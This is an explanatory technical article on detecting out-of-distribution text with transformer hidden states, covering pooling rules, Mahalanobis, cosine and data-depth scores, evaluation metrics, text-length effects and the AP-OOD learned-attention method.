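# Layer selection, pooling and score aggregation for detecting unfamiliar text with transformers

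## How hidden-state distances flag unfamiliar text

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data. An ordinary text classifier needs this check because it assigns every input to one of its known classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a personal-finance assistant that misclassifies an unsupported question as a supported one and returns an unrelated reply. In the paper's tests, BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, classified about 96% of the supported queries correctly. The best system in the comparison caught only 66% of the unsupported queries, even after training on 250 examples of them.

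Text is familiar, or in-distribution (ID), if it comes from the same distribution as a detector's reference data, and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), otherwise. The simplest detector flags a text when the classifier's highest class probability, known as the maximum softmax probability, is low. It fails whenever the classifier is confident about a text unlike anything in its training data. Distance-based detectors instead use the vectors that the model computes on the way to its answer, and measure how far a new text's vectors lie from those of familiar texts. Most of them need only familiar text for fitting, which matters because nobody can list in advance what unfamiliar text will look like.

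### From a text to a grid of vectors

A transformer, the type of neural network behind BERT and most current language models, first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer computes a new vector of the same length for every token, using the token's own vector and those of other tokens, so after a few layers the vector for "bank" differs between a text about rivers and a text about loans. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

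A transformer with $L$ layers turns a text of $n$ tokens into an $L \times n$ grid of vectors, where $h_\ell^j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ after layer $\ell$. The base-size BERT and RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a retrained variant of BERT) have 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, so a 20-token sentence yields 240 vectors, or 184,320 numbers, and a 300-token review yields a grid fifteen times as wide. To compare texts of different lengths, a detector must first reduce their grids to the same size.

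BERT-type models place a special token, CLS, at the start of every input. To turn the pretrained model into a classifier, engineers attach a small classification layer to the last-layer CLS vector $h_L^1$ and continue training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The classification layer receives only this vector as input.

### The chain from grid to decision

Pooling comes first. It reduces the token vectors of one layer to a single vector $z_\ell$ for the whole text. CLS pooling takes $z_\ell = h_\ell^1$ and mean pooling takes

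$$z_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_\ell^j .$$

The detector's designer must then decide how to use the layers. One option is to keep a single layer. Another is feature averaging, which averages the vectors $z_\ell$ of several layers and scores the result once. A third is score aggregation, which scores every layer separately to get a layer-score profile for each text, a list with one score per layer, and then combines those scores.

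Scoring compares the text's vector with a reference set of vectors from stored ID texts and returns one number, $s(x)$, which is usually higher for less familiar text. The detector flags the text if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) mentions, among others, a common recipe that sets $\gamma$ so that the detector accepts about 95% of familiar text. With 1,000 held-out familiar texts, the threshold goes just above the 950th-lowest score. This requires no OOD text. It fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% but doesn't measure how much unfamiliar text the detector will miss.

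### Three scores

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from a mean in units of the data's own spread and correlations. Where the reference texts have class labels, one computes a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

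Here $N_c$ is the number of reference texts in class $c$ and $N$ the total. The score of a new vector $z$ is its squared distance to the nearest class:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

The minimum is there because a familiar text needs to resemble only one class. The class-free version uses one mean $\mu$ and one covariance $\Sigma_0$ for all reference texts together,

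$$s_{\text{free}}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

and so works without labels. Xu and colleagues chose it because many applications, such as summarisation, have no class labels to offer. Estimating a covariance matrix with 768 rows from a few hundred texts is a problem in its own right.

A two-dimensional example shows what the inverse covariance does. Suppose the familiar vectors have mean (0, 0), variance 4 along the first axis, variance 0.25 along the second, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4 = 1$ and $2^2/0.25 = 16$. Two units is one standard deviation along the first axis, so familiar vectors often go that far. Along the second axis it is four standard deviations, and almost none do.

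Class labels can also change the result. Suppose one class has its mean at (−6, 0) and another at (6, 0), each with the same variances around its own mean. The point (0, 0) is three standard deviations from either class mean, so its per-class score is 9. The class-free mean is also (0, 0), so the point's class-free score is 0, the lowest possible, although hardly any familiar vectors lie nearby.

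The nearest-neighbour cosine score drops means and covariances altogether. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, compute the cosine similarity of the new vector with every vector in an ID validation set and take the largest, with a minus sign:

$$s_{\cos}(z) = -\max_{i}\ \frac{\langle z, z_i\rangle}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}.$$

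The score depends only on the direction of $z$, not its length. It uses no labels and assumes no particular distribution for the familiar vectors. However, because it relies on a single closest match, one odd text in the reference set makes everything near it look familiar.

Integrated rank-weighted (IRW) depth measures how central a point is in a cloud. It belongs to a family of statistics called data depths, which extend the idea of the median to many dimensions. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, brought it to text. One draws a random direction $u_k$, projects all the reference vectors and the new vector onto it, and counts what share of the reference vectors falls on each side of the new one. The smaller share is the result for that direction. The depth is the average over $K$ directions:

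$$D_{\text{IRW}}(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\left\{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\langle u_k, z_i - z\rangle \le 0\big],\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\langle u_k, z_i - z\rangle > 0\big]\right\}.$$

The exact depth is an average over every direction on the unit sphere, which the formula approximates by sampling. Colombo and colleagues take the $N$ reference vectors only from the class that the classifier predicts. A point in the middle of the cloud has a depth near 0.5, and a remote point has a depth near 0. Higher depth therefore means more familiar text, the reverse of the other two scores, so a detector must use the negative depth or flag low values. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) lists the depth formula among its anomaly scores without the minus sign, which can easily lead to a sign error in an implementation.

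IRW depth needs no matrix inversion, and Colombo and colleagues report better detection with it than with the Mahalanobis distance in their experiments. However, the two measure slightly different things. For the two points from before and a normally distributed cloud with the same variances, the Mahalanobis distance is 1 for (2, 0) and 16 for (0, 2), but the IRW depths are about 0.20 and 0.19. The second point looks extreme only along directions close to the narrow axis. Along most others, the wide axis dominates the spread, so averaging over all directions nearly hides the anomaly. In 768 dimensions, how the two compare depends on where the unfamiliar texts lie relative to the narrow directions, which only experiments can settle.

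### Measuring a detector

AUROC, one of the two numbers researchers usually use to judge detectors, is the chance that a random unfamiliar (OOD) text gets a more anomalous score than a random familiar (ID) text. It doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. If four familiar texts score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and three unfamiliar ones score 4, 6 and 7, the unfamiliar text has the higher score in eleven of the twelve pairs, so AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC multiplied by 100.

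FPR95, which some papers write as FAR95, is the error rate on one class when the threshold accepts 95% of the other, so lower is better. Papers differ on which class the 95% refers to, called the positive class. Zhou and colleagues treat familiar text as positive, so their figure is the share of unfamiliar text the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) treats unfamiliar text as positive, so its figure is the share of familiar text the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar text. A practitioner can set the threshold for the Zhou version from familiar text alone, but needs unfamiliar examples to set it for the Arora version.

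FPR95 for the same detector can differ widely depending on whether ID or OOD is the positive class. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) reports both versions. On one dataset of assistant queries, an older recurrent network with the maximum-softmax score had an FPR95 of 50.7% with ID as the positive class and 31.2% with OOD. The paper's best detector had 7.3% and 6.8%. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, so it is safer to compare across papers.

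### Kinds of unfamiliarity, and the usual benchmarks

Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on its class label, and background features, which do not. A text can be unfamiliar in either kind of feature. In background shift, the style, genre, length or source changes while the classes stay the same. In their example, a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews receives GoodReads book reviews, which express praise in much the same way but say "book" instead of "movie". In semantic shift, new classes or topics appear while the style stays the same, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

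The distinction matters because a method can do well on one kind of shift and badly on the other. Arora and colleagues compared the maximum softmax probability of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the perplexity of a language model trained on the same familiar text. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is. With short film reviews as familiar text and longer ones as unfamiliar, a background shift, perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.979 and the softmax score 0.662. With five news categories as familiar text and the remaining categories as unfamiliar, a semantic shift, perplexity reached 0.602 and the softmax score 0.789. Neither method is distance-based, but any method tested on only one kind of shift may also do badly on the other.

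Two types of benchmark are common. One treats a sentiment dataset, typically the film-review sentences of SST-2, as familiar text and passages from other corpora, such as newsgroup posts, image captions and sentence pairs from inference tests, as unfamiliar. The other is CLINC150, a dataset by Larson and colleagues. It has 22,500 short queries to an assistant, covering 150 intents (the actions users want), and 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the same style, such as "how are my sports teams doing". *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still uses it.

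Cross-corpus pairs mix both kinds of shift and tend to be easy. Arora and colleagues consider them unrealistic because users mostly know what a system is for and seldom send it input meant for another task. Zhou and colleagues, who rely on such pairs, also ran a harder test in which they withheld one class of a dataset during training and used it as the unfamiliar text. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 0.990 in the cross-corpus setting to 0.755 on a question-classification dataset, and from 0.983 to 0.772 on newsgroup posts. A score above 0.98 on the sentiment benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method can detect new topics in a familiar style.

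Papers differ on what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD) text. Zhou and colleagues exclude the pairing of SST-2 with IMDB because both datasets contain positive and negative film reviews, which the classifier can still label correctly. Arora and colleagues use the same pairing as a standard case of background shift.

### Where the last-layer CLS default came from

The per-class Mahalanobis score came to this field from image classification. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a known result about classifiers. If the vectors of each class follow a normal distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a softmax classifier computes. Lee and colleagues inferred that the vectors entering a trained softmax layer might follow such distributions,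 so they fitted the class means and the shared covariance to the training images and scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and a different image set as OOD data, this score separated the two image sets better than the Euclidean distance or the softmax probability.

Lee and colleagues took their basic score from the "penultimate layer". The term misleads readers used to transformers, because it means the input to the softmax layer, which in a BERT-type classifier is the output of the last transformer layer at the CLS position. They also found that lower layers of image networks often gave better scores, and they combined scores across layers, but the single-layer version became standard for text.

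Podolskiy and colleagues applied the score to intent detection in dialogue systems. They fine-tuned several networks on the known intents of three datasets, including CLINC150, and compared detectors fitted without OOD text. On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis distance on RoBERTa vectors reached an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.971 for the softmax score of the same kind of model and 0.914 for a likelihood-ratio method, previously the best published approach on dialogue data. The margin over softmax was smaller on a second dataset, where both scored above 0.99. On the third, SNIPS, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.976 and softmax 0.953, but results varied so much with the choice of held-out intents that the two ranges overlap.

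They also found that every variant of the Mahalanobis distance, whether per-class or class-free, performed much better than the Euclidean distance. They attributed this to the Euclidean distance ignoring correlations between features. The variants performed similarly to one another, though the class-free one held up better when they reduced the training data.

Their explanation is based on how fine-tuning shapes the space. In RoBERTa fine-tuned on CLINC150, the 150 class means were nearly at right angles to each other and almost equal in length, and the familiar texts clustered tightly around them (the average cosine similarity between a text and its class mean was 0.96). Familiar vectors therefore hardly vary outside a subspace of roughly 150 dimensions, out of several hundred. When Podolskiy and colleagues broke the distance into its components, sorted from the widest direction of the data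 to the narrowest, OOD texts stood out in the components beyond the 150th. Those directions are like the narrow second axis in the two-dimensional example. Familiar text rarely deviates along them, even slightly, so the Mahalanobis distance magnifies small deviations there, while the Euclidean distance does not rescale them. RoBERTa did not show this pattern before fine-tuning.

Podolskiy and colleagues describe the input to their score only as a vector representation of the utterance. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, identify it as the last-layer CLS vector, which Zhou and colleagues also used, and treat that choice as the field's default. It was a natural choice because any fine-tuned classifier already produces this vector. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* likewise describes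 the last layer as the usual choice, but rarely the best. Chen and colleagues also object in principle, because fine-tuning optimises the CLS vector to tell the known classes apart and does not reward keeping the information that would separate known text from unknown.

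## Pooling tokens with the CLS vector, the mean or the last token

Chen and colleagues object to the last-layer CLS vector, but the last layer also holds a vector for every other token, and a detector can use any of them. Fixed pooling rules have no weights to fit, so they add almost no cost and need no extra data. Besides CLS and mean pooling, there is last-token pooling, which takes $h_\ell^n$. Many language models end a text with a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and EOS pooling takes the vector at that token. Element-wise maximum pooling keeps, for each coordinate $k$, the largest value that any token has there:

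$$z_\ell[k] = \max_{j}\ h_\ell^j[k].$$

The resulting vector usually mixes values from many tokens and matches none of them.

Software pads the shorter texts in a batch with extra tokens. Mean and max pooling have to skip this padding, and last-token pooling has to find the last real token. Otherwise, the detector partly measures how much padding each text received. Pooling can also include or exclude special tokens. Chen and colleagues average over all $n$ positions, including the CLS vector, which makes up a fifth of the average for a five-token text.

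### What training puts into each vector

Training shapes a hidden state only through the losses that depend on it. Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023), in *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, describe BERT's two pretraining tasks. In masked language modelling, BERT predicts randomly masked words, and the loss is computed from the vectors at the masked positions. In next-sentence prediction, BERT uses the last-layer CLS vector to decide whether one passage follows another in the corpus.

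BERT's next-sentence pretraining task pushes its CLS vector to encode whether two passages belong together, which is much narrower than what a text is about. Pollano and colleagues note the BERT paper's warning that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning. RoBERTa has no next-sentence task, so no pretraining loss uses its last-layer CLS vector, whose content is a by-product of computing the other vectors. That vector may still separate familiar from unfamiliar text, though training doesn't guarantee this, because a distance score needs a consistent difference between the two rather than a meaningful summary.

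Fine-tuning a classifier changes this, because the classification layer reads the CLS vector. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) describes the class token as a learned vector that joins the input, and observes that, apart from the final feed-forward step, it works like a form of attention pooling. Roughly, the last layer computes

$$z \approx \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j v_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_{j} a_j = 1,$$

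where $v_j$ is a transformed version of token $j$'s vector and the weights $a_j$ depend on the text. CLS pooling is thus also an average of sorts, with weights that fine-tuning has adjusted to the classification task.

In such a classifier, the loss does not depend directly on the other last-layer vectors, but they still change during fine-tuning because every position shares the same layer weights. Their mean should therefore keep more information from pretraining, and less of what separates the known classes, than the vector the classifier uses. For some sentence encoders, however, the developers chose the pooling rule as part of the design. In their comparisons, Chen and colleagues used the last-layer mean for SentenceBERT, as its developers recommend, and the last-layer CLS vector for SimCSE.

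Left-to-right models, the type behind most text generators, can use only tokens 1 to $j$ when computing the vector for token $j$, whereas BERT can use the whole text. Only the last token's vector, $h_\ell^n$, therefore depends on the whole text. On average, a token's vector depends on $(n+1)/2$ tokens, or about half the text. Suppose a 20-token request is ordinary until its last four tokens. The first 16 vectors are exactly what they would be if the request had ended normally, and averaging all 20 dilutes the effect of the last four.

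In a left-to-right model, a CLS-style token at the start of the input is useless because its vector is the same for every text. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compared pooling methods on ordinary classification with Llama-3.2-3B, a small model of this kind. Last-token pooling reached F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.853 and 0.866 on two datasets, and mean pooling reached 0.864 and 0.851. A learnable CLS token at the start reached only 0.301 and 0.000. The experiment involved no unfamiliar text, but it suggests that last-token and mean pooling can support similar classifiers when the model is trained with them. Any large gap between them in detection must then come from something other than class information.

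The last token's vector can depend on the whole text without necessarily summarizing it. A pretrained language model uses this vector to predict the next token, which after a full stop may have little to do with the topic. The vector becomes a kind of summary when a model is fine-tuned to classify text from it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, compared pooling methods on a guard model, a safety classifier with its classification layer on the last token, combined with a Mahalanobis detector. Average recall over eight sets of unsafe conversations, seven of them of unfamiliar kinds, was 44.8% with last-token pooling, 40.6% with the maximum and 39.3% with the mean, against 38.8% for the guard alone.

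### How text length gets into the mean

If each token vector is $h^j = m + \varepsilon_j$, where $m$ is common to the whole text and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise with variance $s$ in each coordinate, and the noise is independent from token to token, then the mean of $n$ tokens has noise variance $s/n$. The mean of a 5-token text therefore has noise variance $s/5$, which is four times the $s/20$ of the 20-token references it is judged against.

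Tokens in one text are not independent, since they share a topic, a style and the context that the layers mix in. If every pair of tokens has noise correlation $\rho$, the variance of the mean is

$$s\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right),$$

which never falls below $\rho s$ however long the text is. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 5-token text has variance $0.6s$ and the 20-token text $0.525s$. The ratio is then only about 1.14.

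Even a small ratio can matter to a Mahalanobis detector, because it adds up over dimensions. For any group of texts whose vectors have covariance $\Sigma_z$ and whose mean differs from the reference mean by $\delta$, the expected class-free score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_{\text{free}}(z)\big] = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_0^{-1}\Sigma_z\big) + \delta^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}\delta .$$

The second term measures how far the group has shifted, which is what one wants to detect, while the trace measures only how spread out the group is compared with the references. With 768 dimensions, 20-token references and no variation except the noise, a familiar 20-token text scores 768 on average, with a standard deviation of about 39 if the noise is normal. A familiar 5-token text has no shift either, but it scores about 3,070 on average with independent noise and about 878 with $\rho = 0.5$. Even 878 is nearly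 three standard deviations too high. Familiar scores from real hidden states usually vary much more, so the gap will be less clear in practice.

Long unfamiliar texts can also go undetected, while short familiar ones cause most of the false alarms. With independent noise, an 80-token text has a trace term of only 192, so it needs a shift term of 576 to score as high as a typical familiar text. This can push AUROC below 0.5 if the unfamiliar texts are less spread out than the familiar ones.

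CLS pooling reduces the effect of text length on variance but doesn't remove it. If each token has independent noise with variance $s$, a weighted average has variance $s\sum_j a_j^2$, which equals $s/n$ only when the weights $a_j$ are equal. Suppose one token gets half the weight and the others share the rest equally. The variance is then about $0.31s$ for 5 tokens and $0.26s$ for 20, a ratio of 1.2 instead of the 4 that equal weights give. Long texts therefore have more noise than they would with mean pooling.

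Text length is a worse problem for max pooling. The largest of 5 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.16 on average, and the largest of 20 is 1.87. Short texts thus have lower values in every coordinate, so their mean shifts as well as their spread. Correlation between tokens weakens this effect too.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned encoders behave this way. Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers, or probes, to recover properties of sentences from the pooled vectors of RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The probe identified sentence length with 48.6% accuracy from the last-layer CLS vector and 61.7% from the last-layer mean. The CLS vector therefore carries some information about length, but less than the mean.

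Whether this helps or hurts on a benchmark depends on the lengths of the familiar and unfamiliar texts. In the semantic-shift tests that Chen and colleagues use, the lengths match closely. Familiar CLINC150 queries average 8 words and out-of-scope ones 9, while familiar and unfamiliar news items average 30 and 29. Lengths differ far more in cross-corpus tests. TREC-10 questions average 10 words, but the unfamiliar sets paired with them average from 13 to 289. A method's success on such pairs can come partly from the difference in length, which simply counting words would also detect.

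Plotting the scores of held-out familiar texts against their length shows whether the scores depend on length, and it requires no unfamiliar text. If they do, using separate thresholds for short, medium and long texts evens out the false-alarm rate across lengths. Separate thresholds cannot make a small shift detectable in a short text if noise hides it.

Mean pooling can also produce vectors that vary little between texts. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (2025) reports very low variance in its mean-pooled vectors and attributes it to tokens that recur in almost every text. The paper uses CLS pooling instead because the low variance distorted its covariance estimates. The effect on detection depends on the score. Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean and rescales the spread, so a uniform loss of variance cancels out. Cosine similarity does neither, so a large component common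 to all texts makes every pair look alike.

### CLS against the mean in fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers

In the most direct comparison, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on each of four datasets, scored texts with the Mahalanobis distance on last-layer vectors, and varied only the pooling. The unfamiliar texts came from datasets for other tasks, and each figure is an average over those datasets and five training runs. Familiar text is the positive class for FAR95.

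| Familiar text | Average length in words | AUROC, CLS | AUROC, mean | FAR95, CLS | FAR95, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 19 | 0.919 | 0.931 | 48.82% | 41.24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 230 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 2.86% | 1.09% |
| TREC-10 (questions) | 10 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 2.25% | 2.88% |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts) | 289 | 0.968 | 0.971 | 15.75% | 14.07% |
| Average | | 0.967 | 0.970 | 17.42% | 14.82% |

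Mean pooling lowers average FAR95 by 2.6 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of that net reduction comes from SST-2, where the detector still accepts two in five unfamiliar texts. The improvements are under two points on IMDB and 20 Newsgroups, and mean pooling is worse on TREC-10.

The loss on TREC-10 is small in absolute terms. The test set has 500 questions, so the threshold depends on the 25 highest-scoring ones and can move by chance. But AUROC, which uses no threshold, also fell, from 0.991 to 0.983. TREC-10 has the shortest texts of the four datasets, and all its unfamiliar sets have longer ones. Averaging should make unfamiliar texts look too familiar in this case, so the result fits the length argument. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, though, and one dataset out of four is weak evidence.

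The mean's gains on tasks other than detection fit the idea that it keeps more general information. On ten probing tasks covering surface features, grammar and meaning, average accuracy was 56.3% for the last-layer CLS vector and 59.8% for the last-layer mean, which did better on all ten. On spotting changes in word order, the CLS vector scored 74.9% and the mean 79.2%. These differences are modest, as are the gains in detection. Chen and colleagues got a much larger improvement when they averaged over all layers as well as tokens, so the last-layer comparison understates what the other tokens can contribute.

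### End-of-sequence pooling in larger language models

The widest comparison of pooling rules on text uses models without fine-tuning on the familiar data. *TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) builds 12 anomaly-detection tasks from eight datasets by treating some classes as normal and others as anomalous. The texts include news, film reviews, phone messages, emails, paper abstracts and encyclopedia entries. The paper compares 33 embeddings, each a combination of model and pooling rule. One comes from GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, two from BERT-large and three from OpenAI's embedding services. The other 27 come from nine versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, each with EOS pooling, the mean and a weighted mean, which usually gives later tokens more weight.

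Ten detectors took each embedding as input. Seven are conventional, such as the distance to the third-nearest neighbour and the one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. The other three are small neural networks. The main results are AUROC values averaged over all ten detectors.

For BERT, mean pooling scores higher than the CLS vector on 8 of the 12 tasks. CLS scores higher on the other 4, but by at most 0.02. The mean leads by 0.20 on the Reuters news task (0.803 against 0.601) and by 0.06 to 0.08 on three of the five encyclopedia tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the mean scores 0.677 and CLS 0.635. This gap is roughly what one would expect from a CLS vector trained only on next-sentence prediction.

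The nine language-model versions come from LLM2Vec, a method for turning text generators into text encoders. Each of the three models appears after masked-token training alone, after additional contrastive training without labels, and after contrastive training with labels. Contrastive training moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of other texts further apart. The table gives the average AUROC over the 12 tasks, calculated from Xiao and Fan's results for each task.

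| Model and training | EOS | Mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, masked-token | 0.607 | 0.627 | 0.621 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive without labels | 0.798 | 0.739 | 0.738 |
| LLaMA-2, contrastive with labels | 0.808 | 0.780 | 0.779 |
| LLaMA-3, masked-token | 0.756 | 0.711 | 0.710 |
| LLaMA-3, contrastive without labels | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| LLaMA-3, contrastive with labels | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.802 |
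| Mistral, masked-token | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.705 |
| Mistral, contrastive without labels | 0.763 | 0.691 | 0.689 |
| Mistral, contrastive with labels | 0.793 | 0.763 | 0.760 |

EOS pooling leads in six of the nine versions, by 0.03 to 0.07, and the mean leads in the other three, by 0.02 to 0.03. The mean and the weighted mean hardly differ. Xiao and Fan call the advantage of EOS significant in most cases, which is a fair summary, but the choice of model and training matters at least as much as the choice of token.

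On the phone-message task, EOS beats the mean in all nine versions, by up to 0.18. On the paper abstracts, where psychology is the normal class, it wins in eight of nine. In a left-to-right model, only the last token depends on the whole text, but that doesn't explain the lead of EOS here. The LLM2Vec recipe removes the left-to-right restriction before training, so every token's vector can depend on all the others. Text length is a more plausible explanation, though nobody has isolated its effect in these data. On the abstracts, the mean gives an AUROC below 0.5 in seven versions, so abstracts from other fields typically looked more familiar than psychology ones. This would happen if the normal texts were more spread out than the anomalies, whether because of their length or the breadth of the subject.

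The averages also hide differences between tasks. Some tasks are little help in comparing pooling methods. In the IMDB task, for example, positive reviews are normal and negative ones anomalous, and no embedding scores above 0.565. On a few other tasks, the mean has a large advantage. With LLaMA-3 after contrastive training without labels, the mean scores 0.948 on one encyclopedia task and EOS scores 0.754.

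### Choosing between the rules

The choice of pooling depends first on the training objective. In a left-to-right classifier, the loss acts on the last token, and only that token depends on the whole text, so last-token pooling is the clear choice. An encoder without fine-tuning has no trained summary token, and the mean is the safer default because BERT's CLS vector did badly on some tasks.

In fine-tuned encoders, the mean did slightly better than the CLS vector on three of the four datasets that Chen and colleagues used, even though the training loss acted on the CLS vector. Every token in such an encoder depends on the whole text, so the mean does too, and it keeps information that class training tends to discard. The gain is small enough that text length can cancel it. The mean is a reasonable choice when the familiar texts have similar, moderate lengths. For a chat assistant that receives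 both three-word and 300-word messages, CLS pooling or length-specific thresholds look better, though this rests mainly on the variance argument and one weak result on TREC-10.

Every fixed pooling rule can lose information needed to detect unfamiliar text. For example, *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that familiar and unfamiliar sequences can have different tokens but the same mean, and no score computed from the mean can then tell them apart. It proposes learned token weights instead.

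## Learned token weights for cases where the mean hides an anomaly

*AP-OOD*, by Hofmann and colleagues, gives an example in which mean pooling hides the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text. Each text has two tokens, each represented by two numbers. A familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while an unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text have a mean near (0, 0). The paper's method, attention pooling for out-of-distribution detection, learns several sets of token weights from familiar text.

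### From the mean to learned queries

The derivation starts from the class-free Mahalanobis distance. For an inverse covariance matrix with $D$ rows, one can always find $D$ vectors $w_k$ such that $\Sigma_0^{-1} = \sum_k w_k w_k^\top$. The distance of a mean-pooled vector $\bar z$ is then a sum of squared gaps between projections:

$$s_{\text{free}}(\bar z) = \sum_{k=1}^{D}\big(w_k^\top \bar z - w_k^\top \mu\big)^2 .$$

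The vectors $w_k$ can be the principal axes of the data, each divided by the standard deviation along it. In the earlier two-dimensional example with variances 4 and 0.25, this gives $w_1 = (1/2, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 2)$, and the point (0, 2) scores $0 + 16$, as before.

The projection $w_k^\top \bar z$ is the plain average of the token projections $w_k^\top h^j$. AP-OOD changes the weights in that average:

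$$p_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_k^j\, w_k^\top h^j, \qquad a_k^j = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_k^\top h^j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(\beta\, w_k^\top h^i)} .$$

This is attention pooling. The vector $w_k$, called a query, sets both the direction of measurement and the weight of each token. The inverse temperature $\beta \ge 0$ controls how uneven the weights are. At $\beta = 0$ all tokens count equally, and for very large $\beta$ only the token with the largest projection counts. The distance of a text $x$ is

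$$d^2(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{M}(p_k - q_k)^2,$$

where $q_k$ is the result of the same pooling over the tokens of all reference texts, joined into one long sequence. Each of the $M$ terms is called a head. With $\beta = 0$, $M = D$ and texts of equal length, the formula is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance again. The lengths must be equal because a reference mean over tokens gives long texts more influence than a mean over texts.

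In the counterexample, one head with $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$ projects the familiar tokens to 2 and −2 and gives them weights of about 0.982 and 0.018. They pool to about 1.93, which is also the approximate reference value $q$. The unfamiliar tokens both project to 0, so they pool to 0, and their squared gap from $q$ is about 3.7. With the noise that Hofmann and colleagues add to each token (standard deviation 0.1 per coordinate), a familiar text has a squared gap of only about 0.02.

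Not every query works. With $w = (1, 0)$, the tokens of both kinds of text project to 1 and −1, so the gap is zero. A head can also miss anomalies on one side. Suppose both tokens of a text lie near (1, 1), which no familiar text does. They pool to 2 under $w = (1, 1)$, almost the familiar value. Under $w = (-1, -1)$ they pool to −2, a squared gap of about 15 from the familiar value. A detector therefore needs several heads and a way to find good ones.

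### Fitting the queries

AP-OOD leaves the language model unchanged and fits only the queries, by gradient descent on $N$ familiar texts. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d^2(x_i) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{M}\log \lVert w_k\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is small when familiar texts lie close to the reference values. Setting every $w_k$ to zero would minimize this term, but it would also give every text, familiar or not, a distance of zero. The second term prevents this because it grows without limit as a query shrinks to zero.

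The log-norm term also sets the right scale. If a single head has $\beta = 0$ and a query of length $r$ along a direction in which the mean-pooled vectors have variance $v$, the loss is $r^2 v - \log r^2$. This is smallest at $r^2 = 1/v$, which is the rescaling that the Mahalanobis distance applies. Apart from constants, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, and the log-norm term comes from its normalising factor.

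No term in the loss stops the heads from learning the same direction. At $\beta = 0$ the smallest loss along a direction is $1 + \log v$, so every single-query head would move towards the direction in which the data vary least, and the heads together would not recover the full Mahalanobis distance. With positive $\beta$ the loss can have several local minima, and heads with different starting points can end in different ones. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed that heads train almost independently. In their test, a head finished with the same weights whether or not a second head trained beside it.

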